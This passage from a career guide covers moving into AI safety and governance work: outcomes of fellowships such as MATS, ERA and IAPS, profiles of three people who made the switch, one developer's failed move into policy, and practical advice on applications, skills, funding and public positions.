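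The best outside check is *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships and found that about 80 per cent still seemed to work in AI safety. The author calls this figure a rough indication because it relied on AI tools and quick judgements. The profiles also cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who left the field may have removed the fellowship from their profiles.

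The data on repeat fellowships is more reliable. Eleven per cent of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, as did 20 per cent of ERA's fellows. The true share is probably higher, because the dataset includes current fellows, who have not had time to start another. Only 12 per cent had done a fellowship before, so applicants don't need to work through a series of smaller programmes first.

None of these figures measures how much a fellowship improves someone's job prospects, because a programme that takes one applicant in 200 should have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. A fair test would compare fellows' jobs a year later with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place, but none of these programmes has published one. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with better skills, 30 with a stronger résumé and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS cautions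 that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

### Three careers and a failed switch

Erich Grunewald was a programmer with a degree in computer engineering. An older profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Erich Grunewald*, lists him as an associate researcher at IAPS, and IAPS's own profile, also titled *Erich Grunewald*, now lists him as a senior researcher. In October 2023 IAPS posted *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*, which he wrote for 80,000 Hours. He also co-wrote a paper on chip smuggling with Tim Fist of CNAS, which built on an earlier IAPS report, and the two sent the government comments on an export rule. By 2026 he was working with Bruna Avellar on location checks for exported chips. Choosing a narrow subject that officials cared about seems to have mattered more than experience designing chips, which neither profile mentions.

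Claire Dennis came from policy. She joined ERA's fellowship in 2023 after a master's degree in public affairs at Princeton, and co-wrote a report on what the United Nations could do about the most capable AI models. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, she then pursued work with the UN and the US government, became a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA says she describes the fellowship as a turning point in her career. ERA has an interest in publishing that view, but the UN report did give her a subject and collaborators within a few months.

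Severin Field, a physics graduate, worked on AI software at Intel. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists his project on how experts see AI safety. He also completed the MATS and IAPS fellowships, and at IAPS he contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI. His route shows that an engineer can move towards policy in stages, and that one fellowship may not be enough.

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* is a software developer's account of a failed move into AI policy. The developer, a philosophy graduate, entered software in 2017 and grew worried about AI in 2019. In 2023, burnt out from coding, the developer chose a Canadian master's degree in international affairs that many people in interesting policy jobs had taken, planning to help researchers and officials understand each other. The developer wrote a thesis on AI crises, sent a senior official regular summaries of safety research and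 completed a government internship. The developer then applied for every government post related to technology policy, and to many outside organisations, but got no interviews and gave up a year after the internship ended.

The developer blames a shortage of jobs in Canada, too little hard policy experience, and a plan that covered what to say in an interview but not how to get one. People in the field had kept saying "wow, you sound super-qualified", but compliments are easy to give and so are weak evidence. It would have been more useful to ask the same people which posts they had filled in the past year and whom they had hired. Publishing the summaries from the start might also have helped more, because an employer could have found them. The developer stresses that this is one case, and even a better plan may have failed because of public spending cuts.

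### The first year, and how it goes wrong

Setting a date to review the plan keeps a bad one from continuing indefinitely. Someone still applying can count their interviews. If 30 applications have produced none, the true rate of getting interviews is probably below 10 per cent, and it makes more sense to change the specialty, the country or the evidence of ability they present than to send another 30. Someone who already has a post can ask whether anybody outside the organisation has used their work, and whether a senior colleague would recommend them.

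A technical post can turn out to be mostly meetings. A new employee who goes a month without opening a dataset, a design or a line of code should take that as a warning sign. Candidates can best avoid such a post by asking, before they accept, what the last person in it produced and how they spent the previous week. For someone who has already taken the job, an auditor or testing team is a natural next move, because these employers value policy experience and still need people to run the tests.

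Engineering skills can fade without the person noticing. They have probably begun to fade when someone cites other people's results but could no longer reproduce them. Doing one technical project a year, with public code or measurements, slows the decline and gives a future employer work to check. Returning to industry is easiest in the first few years after leaving. Knowledge of hardware and security probably stays useful longer than knowledge of this year's AI tools.

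Dependence on one law or funder is easy to miss while the money lasts. A useful test is to ask who would still pay for the skill if the government repealed the law tomorrow. Someone who can trace a chip through five intermediaries, for example, could also work for an insurer, a bank or a newspaper. Changing employer may not end dependence on a funder, because Coefficient Giving supports so many employers in the field. Moving into compliance or audit work is safer because companies pay for it.

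The halfway point of a three-month programme is a better time to start looking for the next post than the last week. IAPS takes about two months to get from its first replies to its final selection, so a fellow who starts looking in the last week will probably have a gap. Extensions can give fellows more time. More than half of the last IAPS cohort stayed for another 4 to 12 weeks, and Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months, which it granted to about 90 per cent of those who applied in a recent cohort. People leaving well-paid jobs should save several months' expenses first, or ask for unpaid leave instead of resigning. GovAI and IAPS also accept a few part-time fellows.

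Taking a public position can rule out some jobs years later. Someone who has campaigned for a halt to AI development may find it hard to get a job at an AI company or in an administration that opposes regulation, and someone who has defended a company may struggle to get one at a watchdog. Candidates usually notice the problem when an interviewer turns from their work to an old post or a signature. Before signing anything, it helps to list the three employers one would most like to work for and consider how each would react. Analysts who want to keep every option open can publish figures that both sides use and leave the recommendations to others. The drawback is that some people do their most useful work by arguing in public. Universities, advocacy groups and governments in other countries will still hire people who do.
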